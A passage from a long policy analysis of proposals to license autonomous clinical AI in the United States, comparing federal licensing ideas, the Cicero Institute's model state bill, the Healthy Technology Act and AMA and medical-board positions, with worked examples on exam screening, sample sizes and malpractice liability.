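| Discipline | Fines, retraining, suspension or loss of licence | Probation, compulsory fixes, suspension or loss of licence |

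Bressman and colleagues would prefer a federal digital licensing board, but they would also use existing institutions. The FDA could test systems before release, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline. Bressman told Medscape that the main aim is stronger oversight after release, which is "not the strength of the FDA" (Awesome Capital, *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?*, 2026, a repost of the Medscape article). The FDA's record on late confirmatory trials partly supports that criticism.

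The journal's accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), calls the proposal "a clever thought experiment". Rittenberg and colleagues see some sense in the analogy because generative AI can have human-like failings, such as gaps in knowledge and lapses of judgement. They think existing rules work well enough for many single-purpose tools. For broader systems, they expect that a central regulator would still have to look for each model's particular dangers before release, and they doubt that licensing boards could readily acquire the necessary expertise.

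### What a median exam score shows

The median in Bergman's first step is the median of exam candidates, who are mostly medical students and residents. An AI that reaches it has matched a typical trainee at answering exam questions, which is different from outperforming the median physician at treating patients. USMLE Step 1 has also reported only pass or fail since 2022, so the office would need the exam's organisers to calculate the median from scores they no longer report.

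Most leading models would probably reach the median anyway. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that GPT-4 beat the USMLE pass mark of roughly 60% by more than 20 percentage points. Later models have scored above 90% on similar questions.

An exam that nearly every system passes does little to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose developers submit 20 systems, of which 10 are safe enough for the clinic. If all 10 safe systems and 9 of the unsafe ones pass, the share of safe systems rises only from 50% before the exam to 53% (10 of 19) among those that pass. If all 10 safe systems but only 2 of the unsafe ones passed a harder exam, that share would be 83% (10 of 12).

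The chest-pain study suggests this is a practical problem, because its nine AI agents differed widely in how often they missed dangerous conditions. All nine probably ran on models that could pass the USMLE, and if so, a hospital could not have used the exam to tell which one to avoid.

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told Medscape that AI needs its own tests because it doesn't reason as people do. McCoy describes models as having a "fragile frontier", meaning they can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. A medical student with a high score has also spent years in hospitals, so the score usually comes with some ability to question and examine patients, but an AI can get the same score without having dealt with a patient. In 2021 the USMLE's organisers dropped the part with actors playing patients, so the exam no longer tests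 those skills directly.

An exam score also doesn't show how dangerous the errors are. An AI that scores 95% on a 280-question exam gets 14 questions wrong, and its score is the same whether those 14 are scattered across rare diseases or are all about dangerous drug doses.

Bergman and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Hurroz quotes them as calling written exams "important but incomplete evidence of clinical competence". They also cite the NOHARM study, in which the best language model outperformed physicians on safety, but it also tested responses to cases and did not follow patients whom the AI had treated alone.

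The exam is still worth keeping as a quick first check. It could screen out a weak model that a company chose to save money, or detect an update that damaged the model's medical knowledge. A better exam for granting authority would use the purpose-built tests that Bressman and colleagues suggest. It could include patients who don't mention a drug they take, records with an old, incorrect diagnosis, and cases where the right answer is to fetch a doctor.

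### What the supervised period must establish

If almost every serious applicant passes the exam, most of the screening has to happen in the supervised period. In the interview, Bergman gives a precise mark for the exam, but for the supervised period asks only for adequate performance on a set number of patients. That number should depend on which error worries the regulator most.

In a rural clinic, that error is probably failing to refer a patient who urgently needs a doctor. Suppose 2% of patients urgently need one, and the regulator wants to be 95% confident that the AI refers at least 95% of them. If the AI makes no such mistake, it has to see 59 urgent patients, because an AI that refers only 95% of them would have just under a 5% chance (0.95^59) of referring all 59. At 2% of visits, that means seeing about 2,950 patients in all. If the regulator allows one mistake, the AI has to see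 93 urgent patients, or about 4,650 patients in all. At 20 visits a day, seeing even 2,950 patients would take about seven months of working days.

A short trial of 250 patients would be far less informative, because only about five of them would need urgent care. An AI that missed one urgent patient in five would still have about a one-in-three chance of catching all five.

Several clinics could pool their cases to reach the total sooner. But Bergman also wants every health system to test an AI on its own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Although its maker had reported good results, University of Michigan researchers found in 2021 that it missed two thirds of the sepsis patients at their hospital. A sensible compromise would be to measure the rate of rare, dangerous errors across many clinics and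 have each new clinic run a smaller check for local problems, such as missing records or patients who speak another language.

The supervised period must also produce evidence about the AI working alone, which remains scarce. Hurroz points out that much of the evidence in the *JAMA* paper, including the earlier Kenyan study and a randomised trial in Pakistan, concerns doctors using AI. The AI could record its decision before the clinician gives an opinion, and other doctors could later judge both against what happened to the patient. If the reviewing clinician only reads and approves the AI's answer, the clinic may get a high agreement rate like Utah's, and its meaning would be just as unclear.

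### The Healthy Technology Act

A bill in Congress would open a much shorter route to prescribing. U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would let an AI count as a licensed practitioner under the federal law that requires a prescription from one. According to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a state statute would have to authorise the AI to prescribe, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or otherwise authorise it.

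Under the proposal, an AI's lisinopril renewals would no longer have to be issued under a physician's name, as they are now in Utah. Utah's temporary waiver for one company might not qualify, however, because it is not clearly a statute that authorises an AI to prescribe.

The bill requires no licensing exam, supervised period or renewal, and has no rules on liability. A state could add these but would not have to. The FDA's routes to authorisation also differ greatly in how much they require of a company. One route the bill accepts, 510(k), lets a company win authorisation by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Once the FDA had authorised one prescribing AI, a competitor might therefore qualify by resembling it, without a trial as demanding as IDx-DR's.

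A representative introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. By July 2026 it had received no vote. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### One model, many patients

Licensing boards deal with doctors one at a time, but a single AI could treat patients in thousands of clinics. Suppose 20,000 patients a year take two drugs that are dangerous together, and 1,000 doctors each treat 20 of them. If 3% of the doctors don't know about the danger, they put 600 patients at risk. If one AI treated all 20,000 patients and had a 3% chance of having the same gap, it would also put 600 at risk on average, but the actual number would be either zero or 20,000.

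The shared fault is easier to find, though. Each of the 30 uninformed doctors has only 20 such patients, so nobody may notice a pattern, whereas one would appear quickly among the AI's patients if somebody combined their records. If the company corrected the fault within two weeks, about 770 patients would have been exposed. The licensing proposals address repeated errors mainly through monitoring, complaints to a board and hospitals' power to switch the AI off. How well these measures work depends on their speed, since an annual report would arrive after all 20,000 patients had been exposed.

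### A licence for a model that changes

Doctors usually change slowly after they qualify, but a developer can replace a model overnight. Bressman and colleagues propose retesting models every year with updated tests. If a company released an update every three months, three new versions could enter clinical use between annual tests.

A licence tied to a fixed version would close that gap, because the company would have to rerun the tests before each release, as it would under the FDA's pre-agreed update plans. The company could also run the new version on stored cases from the supervised period and have clinicians review every changed decision. This wouldn't test how the new version questions patients, because the old version chose the questions in those cases, so a major update would still need a shorter supervised period with real patients.

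### Discipline and liability

Doctors have a strong personal reason to be careful because they might lose their licence, but an AI has no career or income to protect, so penalties have to influence the company that makes it and the clinic that uses it. Bressman and colleagues would let boards put a system on probation, demand fixes or extra safeguards, and suspend or revoke its licence. A public database would list disciplined models, which should make it harder for a company to sell a faulty model elsewhere without customers finding out.

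Requiring a company to fix its AI may work better than requiring a doctor to retrain, because the company can install the fix in every clinic and test whether it worked. Revoking an AI's licence is harder than removing one doctor, whose patients can often find another, because an AI that runs hundreds of rural clinics may be many patients' only nearby care. Like a state sandbox, the licence would need a plan for who takes over the patients' care.

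The two proposals also differ on who is liable for errors. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable under restricted licences and for higher-risk functions, and would make the developer liable as the AI gained autonomy in lower-risk work. According to Hurroz, Bergman and colleagues would make the developer primarily responsible and the institution that uses the AI secondarily responsible. Their approach suits an autonomous AI better, since a clinician who never saw the case could not have prevented the error. As with IDx-DR, liability would give the developer a financial reason to prevent errors.

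Hurroz wants lawmakers to settle malpractice rules before issuing any licences. Patients can already sue under ordinary law, but a court might take years to decide which company was at fault. Congress or a state could avoid much of that delay by requiring the developer to accept liability and carry insurance as a condition of the licence.

### Who would issue the licence

Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies are lobbying for a single national licence that would let them operate without separate approval in every state. Bressman also wants national standards, but mainly because medicine adopted them more than a century ago to protect patients from unevenly trained practitioners. Penn LDI published this argument in response to state experiments such as Utah's. A company can benefit from having a single regulator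 even if it is lax, so support for a national licence doesn't imply support for Bressman's standards.

The Federation of State Medical Boards formed a group in May 2026 to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The American Medical Association rejects physician licences for AI, while the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would have states license AI services without waiting for Congress.

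## The Cicero Institute's model bill for AI providers

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would let a state license companies to diagnose patients and prescribe drugs with AI. A company could be treating patients about four months after applying. The institute, a conservative think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, writes model bills for state legislators to introduce. It released the first version of this one in January 2026 as the AI Medical Services Act, followed by version 2.0 on 17 August and version 2.1 on 25 September. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), version 2.1 has the same main mechanisms as version 2.0.

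### A licence for a company

The bill creates a new type of health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", which is the company that runs the AI. It owes patients a professional duty, as a doctor does, and they can sue it. It needs malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's and a bond of at least $50,000. For supervised or fully autonomous services, it must also name a physician as medical director. The director oversees safety but is not automatically liable for the AI's mistakes.

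The company also needs a plan for closing down. If it fails or loses its licence, it must transfer patients' records within 72 hours, but the bill doesn't require it to have clinicians ready to take over their care. A rural patient whose AI provider closed could therefore be left with nobody to renew a prescription.

The Cicero Institute presents the bill as regulating medical practice, which is a state power, rather than devices, which the FDA regulates. One class of licence covers services that don't rely on FDA clearance. In January, the institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026) told investors and startups that they could use this route "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". That promise looks doubtful, because the bill doesn't authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits. Software that itself issues prescriptions falls outside the FDA's exclusion for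 decision support, so a company with a state licence might still need the agency's permission. It is also unclear whether federal law would treat a licensed company as a practitioner who can prescribe.

### The grid of autonomy and condition

Whether a service needs a licence depends on how independently the AI acts and how serious the patient's condition is. Licence codes range from L1, for advice in critical conditions, to L3, for full autonomy.

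| Condition | Informational AI | Advisory AI | Supervised autonomous AI | Fully autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, or L2 if it orders tests, drugs or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | L1, if its advice substitutes for a clinician's judgement | L2 | L3 |

An AI that renewed lisinopril while a doctor could intervene would need an L2 licence, and one that worked alone would need an L3 licence. Companies at either level may prescribe any drug within their approved scope except controlled substances.

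Every fully autonomous service needs L3, whether it reminds healthy people about vaccinations or treats heart attacks. The grid therefore distinguishes between mild and serious conditions only when the AI has less autonomy. For fully autonomous AI, the state would have to make that distinction through the benchmarks and the limits on each licence.

The bill classifies a condition by how the patient presents, not by the final diagnosis. This is fair to a company that could not have known better, but it leaves a gap in the licensing requirement. Advisory AI can give suggestions directly to patients and needs no licence for non-critical conditions, so a service that mistook a heart attack for indigestion might have been exempt from licensing when it gave the dangerous advice.

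The Iowa Legislature's version had another gap. It required a licence for supervised AI that treated conditions "both chronic and noncritical", so it seems to have left out an ear infection, which is not chronic. Version 2.0 covers conditions that are either chronic or non-critical.

### From application to full licence

Suppose a company applies on 1 March for an L2 licence to renew blood pressure prescriptions. The director of the state's licensing division would handle the application.

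| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| By 31 March | The director tells the company what is missing; if the director does not respond, the application counts as complete |
| By 29 June | The director grants or denies a provisional licence; a full research ethics review can add 30 days |
| Provisional licence, normally at least two years | The company treats patients in a regulatory sandbox, under any limits the director sets |
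| Upgrade from L2 to L3 | The company applies with sandbox data showing that its performance equals or exceeds human benchmarks |
| Full licence | The director finds that performance meets or exceeds human benchmarks and that the company has met the other agreed safety benchmarks |

During the provisional period, the director may, but does not have to, cap the number of patients, restrict the service to certain areas or conditions, or require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions. A company can apply for L3 at the start, since the bill includes a notice for patients of autonomous providers with provisional licences. Utah's sandbox, by contrast, began with a doctor approving every renewal.

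The two-year provisional period is also not fixed. The director can grant a full licence early if the company has "clearly demonstrated" that it meets the benchmarks. Version 2.0 also sets no maximum, so a company that never quite met the benchmarks might stay provisional for years. Iowa's bill limited the initial licence to two years, though the company and the state could agree to a temporary extension.

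Some patients can use the service despite limits on its location or number of patients. They must consent, and a physician must confirm that they qualify, for example because they have several chronic conditions or live in an area short of health professionals. Many adults with high blood pressure also have diabetes and might therefore qualify, so a cap of 1,000 patients might do little to limit how many people an undetected fault could harm. Iowa's version let this exception override every restriction, including a requirement for physician review, but Version 2.0 leaves physician review in place. The exception may miss some people it is meant to help, since a patient who can't get an appointment must first find a physician to confirm that they qualify.

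### If the state misses the deadline

If the director hasn't decided by the deadline, the company can obtain a provisional licence automatically by having an authorised representative swear, under penalty of perjury, that the company meets the minimum requirements for insurance, bonding, safety, reporting and compliance. The licence takes effect immediately and lasts 90 days or until the director makes a final decision, whichever comes first. In the example, a licence issued on 29 June would expire by 27 September.

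The Cicero Institute wants to prevent "bureaucratic pocket vetoes", in which officials block a company by never answering. The risk is real, especially in a small agency, because nobody would blame it for a service that never opened. The 90-day expiry also makes the automatic licence much less generous than a two-year one.

But a director who hasn't decided on an application probably hasn't set limits on the service either. An autonomous AI that renewed 500 prescriptions a day could issue 45,000 in 90 days without any physician confirming its first decisions. A safer default would be to let the company start automatically only if a physician approved every decision. The company could then begin collecting data, and the state's delay would not by itself give an untested AI authority to prescribe.

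### Evidence from supervised patients

Sandbox data could make an AI look ready for autonomy when it isn't. Suppose an L2 service handles 10,000 renewals and, without supervision, would issue 20 dangerous ones. The supervising doctors stop 15, so five reach patients. If doctors working without AI would have issued ten dangerous renewals, the service appears twice as safe as they are, even though the AI alone would have been twice as dangerous.

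| | Dangerous renewals per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 10 |
| AI with supervising doctors | 5 |
| AI alone | 20 |

The bill calls for data "demonstrating performance equivalent to or exceeding human benchmarks", but it doesn't specify whether errors that a supervisor caught count against the AI. They should count if the company wants to remove the supervisor. The director could insist on counting them without any change to the bill, but a director under pressure to approve an upgrade could also accept data on patients' outcomes alone.

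### Why restricting authority is harder than widening it

The director can widen one company's authority without a vote, but a general restriction on AI providers also needs the support of a nine-member advisory board, whose members the governor appoints and can remove at any time.

| Change | Board's role | What the director needs |
|---|---|---|
| Give one company a full licence or more autonomy | Advice only | A finding that it meets or exceeds the human benchmarks |
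| Restrict, suspend or revoke one company's licence | Advice only | Written findings with substantial evidence, for example that care fell below the accepted standard |
| Adopt a rule or benchmark that materially restricts AI providers or makes it harder to enter the market | Six of nine votes | Written findings, substantial evidence of a risk to patients, and proof that the restriction is the least restrictive way to address it |

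The director could suspend a company's licence without a board vote if its AI began to overlook high potassium results, so the two-thirds vote does not stop the state from acting against a dangerous service. The company could challenge the suspension, and the bill has no emergency procedure of its own, so how quickly the suspension took effect would depend partly on the state's general administrative law.

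The vote matters more when several companies' services have the same fault. Five services might use the same language model and stop asking patients about kidney disease after an update. The director could act against a company whose patients had been harmed, but requiring all five to check a recent potassium result would probably take six of the board's nine votes. The board has four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four people with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI or patient safety. The last four could block the rule even if everyone else supported it.

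In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" usually means evidence that a reasonable person could accept, which is a lower standard than it sounds. The requirement to use the least restrictive means may be harder to meet, since the companies could argue that asking patients about their kidneys would be enough. The state would then have to show that patients often don't know about their kidney problems or don't mention them.

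The same voting requirement applies to benchmarks. A director could lower the required detection rate for dangerous potassium results from 95% to 90% without a vote, but would probably need six votes to raise it again. Companies might even argue that the first strict benchmark is a new barrier to entry.

The Cicero Institute defends the two-thirds rule as protection against "professional turf wars", in which doctors and nurses try to use safety rules to keep competitors out. That concern is reasonable, but the board has only four clinicians, too few to win a simple majority on their own. A state could therefore require written evidence for new restrictions without the two-thirds vote. It could also require the same vote to lower a benchmark as to raise one.

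Two other provisions make it harder to restrict AI services. The bill presumes that AI services within its scope are authorised unless there is "a specific, data-backed safety risk", although it also requires companies to show that they meet the benchmarks. If the data were too sparse to show either safety or danger, a court might have to decide which provision prevailed. The bill also bars other licensing boards from restricting reliance on a licensed AI service. A nursing board that wanted nurses to double-check an AI's drug orders might therefore lack the power to require it.

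Permission can spread between states more easily than restrictions can. A company with an unrestricted licence in one state could get one in a second state without repeating the provisional period. The second state could refuse if the first state's framework was materially less protective. But two states with identical laws might have directors who apply them very differently, so a lenient decision in one could give the company access to patients in both.

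### What "human benchmarks" leaves undefined

The bill's human benchmark is the performance of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. This resembles the malpractice standard and can be lower than the median. Suppose an expert ranked 100 doctors from best to worst and considered the first 90 reasonably prudent. An AI that performed as well as the 90th would meet the benchmark even though 89 doctors were better. The bill could therefore grant full autonomy to an AI that does not outperform the median physician. The federal licensing plan at least uses the median exam candidate as its benchmark.

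The director would have to settle several other matters. For an AI that renews lisinopril, the bill's wording seems to allow any benchmark in the table.

| | Lenient benchmark | Strict benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Any prescriber whose care is acceptable | The median primary care physician with the patient's full record |
| Outcome | Agreement with the supervising doctor | Dangerous potassium results and hospital admissions within 90 days |
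| Sample | 250 renewals | 30,000 renewals, with enough patients who have kidney disease to report them separately |
| Measurement | The company's own report | Outside reviewers who don't know which decisions came from AI |

The bill calls for accuracy and safety. Its benchmarks "may" include results for subgroups, false alarms, missed cases and real-world outcomes, but these are all optional, so an AI could pass based on average accuracy alone.

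The sample size matters because an AI can satisfy "meets or exceeds" by luck. Suppose doctors make one serious error per 1,000 patients and the AI makes two. In a sandbox with 1,000 patients, the AI would have about a 14% chance of making no serious errors. The director could reduce this risk by setting a non-inferiority margin and requiring enough patients to test it, as MASAI did for breast screening.

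The company supplies most of the evidence. It files annual performance reports and must report harmful events, but version 2.0 sets no deadline for reporting those events. Nolla Health's agreement in Utah, by contrast, sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting severe harm. Under the model bill, the director can conduct audits and may accept accreditation by an independent organisation, but doesn't have to require outside evaluation.

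An auditor might also struggle to reconstruct what went wrong. The company must keep each version of its software and instructions for two years so that the state can replay a patient's case. But Version 2.0 of the bill exempts parts the company cannot access, such as another developer's general-purpose language model. That model may have made the clinical decision, and a replay with a different version of it might give a different answer. The state could require companies to use models whose developers agree to preserve old versions.

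### Shortages and unregulated apps

The sponsors mainly argue that delay also harms patients. Rural hospitals are closing, specialists are scarce and patients wait for diagnoses. The Cicero Institute calls these shortages and waiting times "present harms, not hypothetical ones". In a separate summary, it says licensed AI could handle routine diagnosis and screening while doctors concentrate on complex cases. Its proposal would also pay companies mainly for keeping patients healthy instead of for each service, which could discourage unnecessary tests.

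This is a good reason to test AI where patients can't see a doctor, but the bill doesn't require companies to work there. The director can restrict a provisional service to underserved areas, while a full licence allows practice throughout the state. A company might find it more profitable to serve well-insured people in cities.

The sponsors also argue that people will use medical AI whatever legislators do. Many already use consumer apps with no malpractice insurance or clinical supervision. A licensed service would give injured patients someone to sue and give the state data about mistakes. But exempt apps, including those that advise patients on non-critical conditions, could continue as before, so the bill would add a regulated alternative while leaving most of the unregulated use its sponsors describe in place.

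During the provisional period, the bill also caps damages for harm such as pain and suffering, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. The cap may attract companies, but it leaves patients uncompensated for part of the harm from mistakes while the evidence is weakest. Utah's November draft law would give no protection from malpractice claims, according to Nonalgorithmic.

### Objections from nurses, doctors and a free-market group

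Vicky Byrd, chief executive of the Montana Nurses Association, argues in AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* that the bill would give hospitals another reason not to invest in safe staffing, especially in rural areas. AFT is a union that represents nurses as well as teachers. Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, adds that fewer doctors will choose primary care if AI takes over its routine visits. If Massey is right, the bill could deepen the shortage it is meant to relieve, and the state would find it harder to withdraw an AI because fewer doctors could take over its work. There is little evidence for this prediction, but a state could check it during the provisional period by tracking recruitment into primary care.

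Massey also says there would be no accountability, which overstates the problem. The company would have insurance, could face lawsuits and could lose its licence. However, no individual clinician would necessarily answer for a particular decision.

AFT also warns that hospitals could challenge staffing rules by citing the bill's language against protecting the economic interests of professions. In version 2.0, this language is in the statement of purpose, and the specific ban applies to other licensing boards. The language probably wouldn't overturn a staffing law by itself, but a hospital's lawyers might cite it in a dispute over an unclear one.

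The Iowa Independent Physician Group objected to the loss of human review. Its lobbyist, Dennis Tibben, told legislators that a trained person should serve as "a safety check", particularly while the models are new (Iowa Public Radio, *House bill would expand AI use in health care*, 2026). In the trials of doctors working with AI, such a check didn't always improve decisions. Tibben's argument is still persuasive for a new service, because nobody yet knows how often its AI makes dangerous mistakes.

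Some opponents thought the bill regulated too much. Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, scored Idaho's version at −6 for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group, and objected to its new board, fees, insurance requirements and fines. A state that wants to use AI to expand access has to consider these costs, since a small company may struggle to pay them. But most of them pay for the supervision and compensation that make it reasonable to let an AI treat patients.

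### The Idaho and Iowa bills and the ALEC draft

Idaho legislators introduced their version on 25 March 2026, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 945* (2026). Two days later, Tim Frost of Cicero Action presented it to the Idaho House Business Committee, whose members asked about human oversight, hacking and technology experts on the board. The committee then voted to hold the bill, according to its *Minutes* (2026), and it went no further.

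An Iowa subcommittee recommended the bill on 24 March, six days after its introduction, but LegiPlex's *Iowa House Bill HSB766* (2026) lists no later action. Only Cicero's lobbyist spoke in favour at the hearing. Neither legislature held a full vote, so the failures are weak evidence of how most members would have voted.

The proposal may return elsewhere. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which conservative state legislators and businesses develop model laws, posted a nearly identical draft called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The draft would become official ALEC policy only if a task force voted for it and the legislators on the board then approved it. The Montana Nurses Association is watching for a bill in that state.

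By contrast, a Delaware bill that had passed the state's House by January 2026 would prohibit AI from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant (American College of Surgeons, 2026). The bill might not block Cicero's plan, because the plan would license a company as a new type of provider instead of licensing the AI as a doctor.

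## The American Medical Association's plan: authority by function and liability by control

The AMA opposes physician licences for AI, but in October 2026 it set out terms on which AI agents could take over part of a physician's work, with authority granted for one function at a time. Two weeks later it published a second framework, which would make whoever was in control liable if clinical AI harmed a patient.

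### Permission for one function

The main principle of the American Medical Association's framework is that an AI must earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it by continuing to perform well. Its four guiding questions concern which tasks an AI may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). The answers are also meant to guide liability and licensure (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*).

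For lisinopril, the task might be renewing an existing prescription at the same dose for up to 90 days, and the situation might be an adult with stable blood pressure and a normal potassium result from the past year. The evidence would have to come from similar patients, and a named company or clinic would be responsible for mistakes. The AI could not raise the dose, or renew the drug for someone with failing kidneys, until somebody had tested it on those tasks too.

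A doctor's licence is much broader. A dermatologist may legally treat heart failure, and the main obstacles are hospitals, insurers and the dermatologist's own caution. According to a footnote in the framework, licensing an AI would authorise it for a defined function and would not be a licence to practise medicine. In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes the policy as clarifying the boundaries around the technology.

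The footnote and the November policy are compatible, and together they permit more than the policy's headline suggests. Bressman and Bergman also want licences limited to defined tasks, so the AMA could reject their terminology and still accept something close to their plan.

The AMA wants a clear line between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine, but that line is harder to draw in law because state laws generally define the practice of medicine by what someone does, and diagnosing and prescribing usually count. An AI that sends a renewal to the pharmacy by itself is prescribing, and calling it a tool would not make a wrong renewal any less dangerous. To allow autonomous renewals, a state would have to change its definition or make an exception, as Utah did for Doctronic.

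### When performance slips

Most arrangements for clinical AI cover how a system gets authority more fully than how it keeps it, so the AMA's second condition is welcome. Applying it would require somebody to choose a number, and the right number is less obvious than it seems.

If an AI issues 5,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous, it will issue five dangerous renewals a month on average. If the regulator restores doctors' review after any month with ten or more, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 3% of months, or in roughly one year in three, even when the AI has not got worse. If the true rate doubles to two in 1,000, the probability of triggering the rule is only 54% in the first month, but about 90% within three months.

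Three months at the doubled rate would add about 15 dangerous renewals. A lower trigger would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. A false alarm is tolerable if it only brings back doctors' review for a few weeks, but much less so if it closes the service. That is a good reason to make the first response to poor results mild and automatic.

### The June resolutions

In June 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, had taken a stricter position. According to the AMA, the delegates resolved that AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker", and that physician oversight is essential whenever AI is used in patient care. In one resolution, they told the AMA's leaders to seek laws requiring AI tools to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician.

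That resolution began with the Texas Medical Association, which had adopted a policy against AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool and asked its delegates to take the idea to the national meeting, as its *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* explains.

The June and October positions conflict over an AI system that has good evidence but works without a doctor. Under the October framework, evidence can earn an AI authority, so a renewal service that had performed well in 30,000 cases should be able to work alone. The June position would rule this out regardless of the results, because it requires a treating physician to direct every tool. AMA policy before June was closer to the October framework. A resolution submitted for the June meeting quotes existing policy that bases oversight on the risk of harm, the evidence and the level of automation,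 among other things.

One way to reconcile the two is to read "direction" loosely. A doctor could enrol a patient in a renewal programme once, setting the drug, the dose and the required blood tests, and the AI could then issue renewals within those limits. Prescribers already delegate work to pharmacists on similar terms. This would suit patients who have a regular doctor, but those without a primary care provider, who probably have the most to gain from the AI, would have nobody to enrol them.

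The House of Delegates also asked the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous and semiautonomous AI, so it had not completely closed the question. Some of the June policies would improve any arrangement. The AMA wants the AI that insurers use to review claims to be audited every year, and again after any significant change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. Utah could reasonably ask the same of Doctronic, whose agreement lets the company retune its AI without repeating the first phase.

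The AMA also has a less visible means of enforcement through insurance payments. Under its existing policy, insurers should pay for AI care only if the system complies with state medical practice and licensure laws. A company might then find it hard to earn any money from its AI in a state that had not authorised it, even if nobody prosecuted the company for practising medicine without a licence.

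### The state medical boards

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors, published its own recommendations on 8 December 2026. It wants physician-level standards, tighter oversight and clearer accountability for AI that delivers medical services such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026).

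The recommendations have no force until individual boards adopt them, and adoption may not be enough. Boards have power over people with licences, so a board can discipline the physician whose name is on an AI's prescriptions, but it may need a new statute to act against the company that built the AI. Boards also do not always prevail over state governments, as Utah showed when it refused to suspend Doctronic's pilot.

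"Physician-level" is also ambiguous. Boards license doctors who are competent, so an AI could meet that standard and still be worse than the median physician, as it could under the model bill's benchmark. If the boards meant the median instead, they would be asking more of AI than they ask of half the doctors they license. That might be justified, since one AI can repeat an error across thousands of patients, but a board would have to specify which standard it meant.

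The federation and the AMA have disagreed about accountability before. Law360 reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, complained that an earlier set of the federation's principles would make the physician "solely liable" for harm from AI tools. Ehrenfeld wanted shared liability, with most of it on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or install AI badly.

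### How malpractice law could push doctors out

Liability rules can move decision authority even if no legislature votes to move it. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, made this argument well before language models could diagnose patients. Two of them were law professors and the third, Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers show that AI diagnoses some conditions better than doctors do.
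2. Malpractice law then treats the AI as the standard of care, meaning the level of care a patient is entitled to expect. A hospital that relies on human diagnosis can be sued when the diagnosis is wrong.
3. A doctor who overrides the AI takes "a terrible malpractice risk", because the AI was more likely to be right.
4. Hospitals need fewer diagnosticians and train fewer, so human skill declines.
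5. Nearly all new medical data then come from the AI's own decisions, and nobody may notice if some of them are consistently wrong.

They call the last stage a diagnostic monoculture. An AI might regularly mistake one disease for another in patients with a certain set of symptoms. As long as some doctors diagnose such patients independently, a few correct diagnoses reach the records the next AI learns from, but if every doctor follows the AI, the records repeat its mistake.

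They propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a physician. A hospital that let AI diagnose alone would then fall below the standard, and the law would stop encouraging hospitals to remove doctors from diagnosis. They admit this would be expensive, because the hospital would pay for both the AI and the doctor. They also consider other remedies, including a control group, taxes on AI, exceptions to malpractice law and rival teams that check each other's work.

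### Better technology and the standard of care

The second step is weaker than it looks because courts have traditionally judged doctors by what competent doctors actually do. A better test therefore need not become the legal standard until doctors have adopted it, whereas in most other industries a court can find a whole trade careless for ignoring a better technology.

One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Supreme Court of Washington State held two ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a young woman's eye pressure before glaucoma damaged her sight. The profession did not routinely test people under 40, but the court ruled against them because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. An accurate AI that costs a few dollars a case would fit that description well. However, few courts have followed the decision.

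In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that a doctor is legally safest giving standard care whatever the AI recommends, which is nearly the opposite of what Froomkin and colleagues concluded. If an AI correctly recommends an unusual dose and the doctor gives the usual one, the patient may be worse off, but the doctor has done what other doctors do. The law would then encourage doctors to use AI to confirm decisions they had already made, and much of its value would be lost.

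Both accounts may be right at different times. Price and colleagues describe the period before AI becomes normal practice, and Froomkin and colleagues describe the period after. The slow adoption of IDx-DR suggests that the first period can be long. A patient who sued a clinic for not offering IDx-DR would have had trouble showing that other clinics offered it.

### What mock jurors make of an override

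The third step is easier to test, because researchers can describe a case to members of the public and ask who was at fault. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story about a cancer patient. An AI recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

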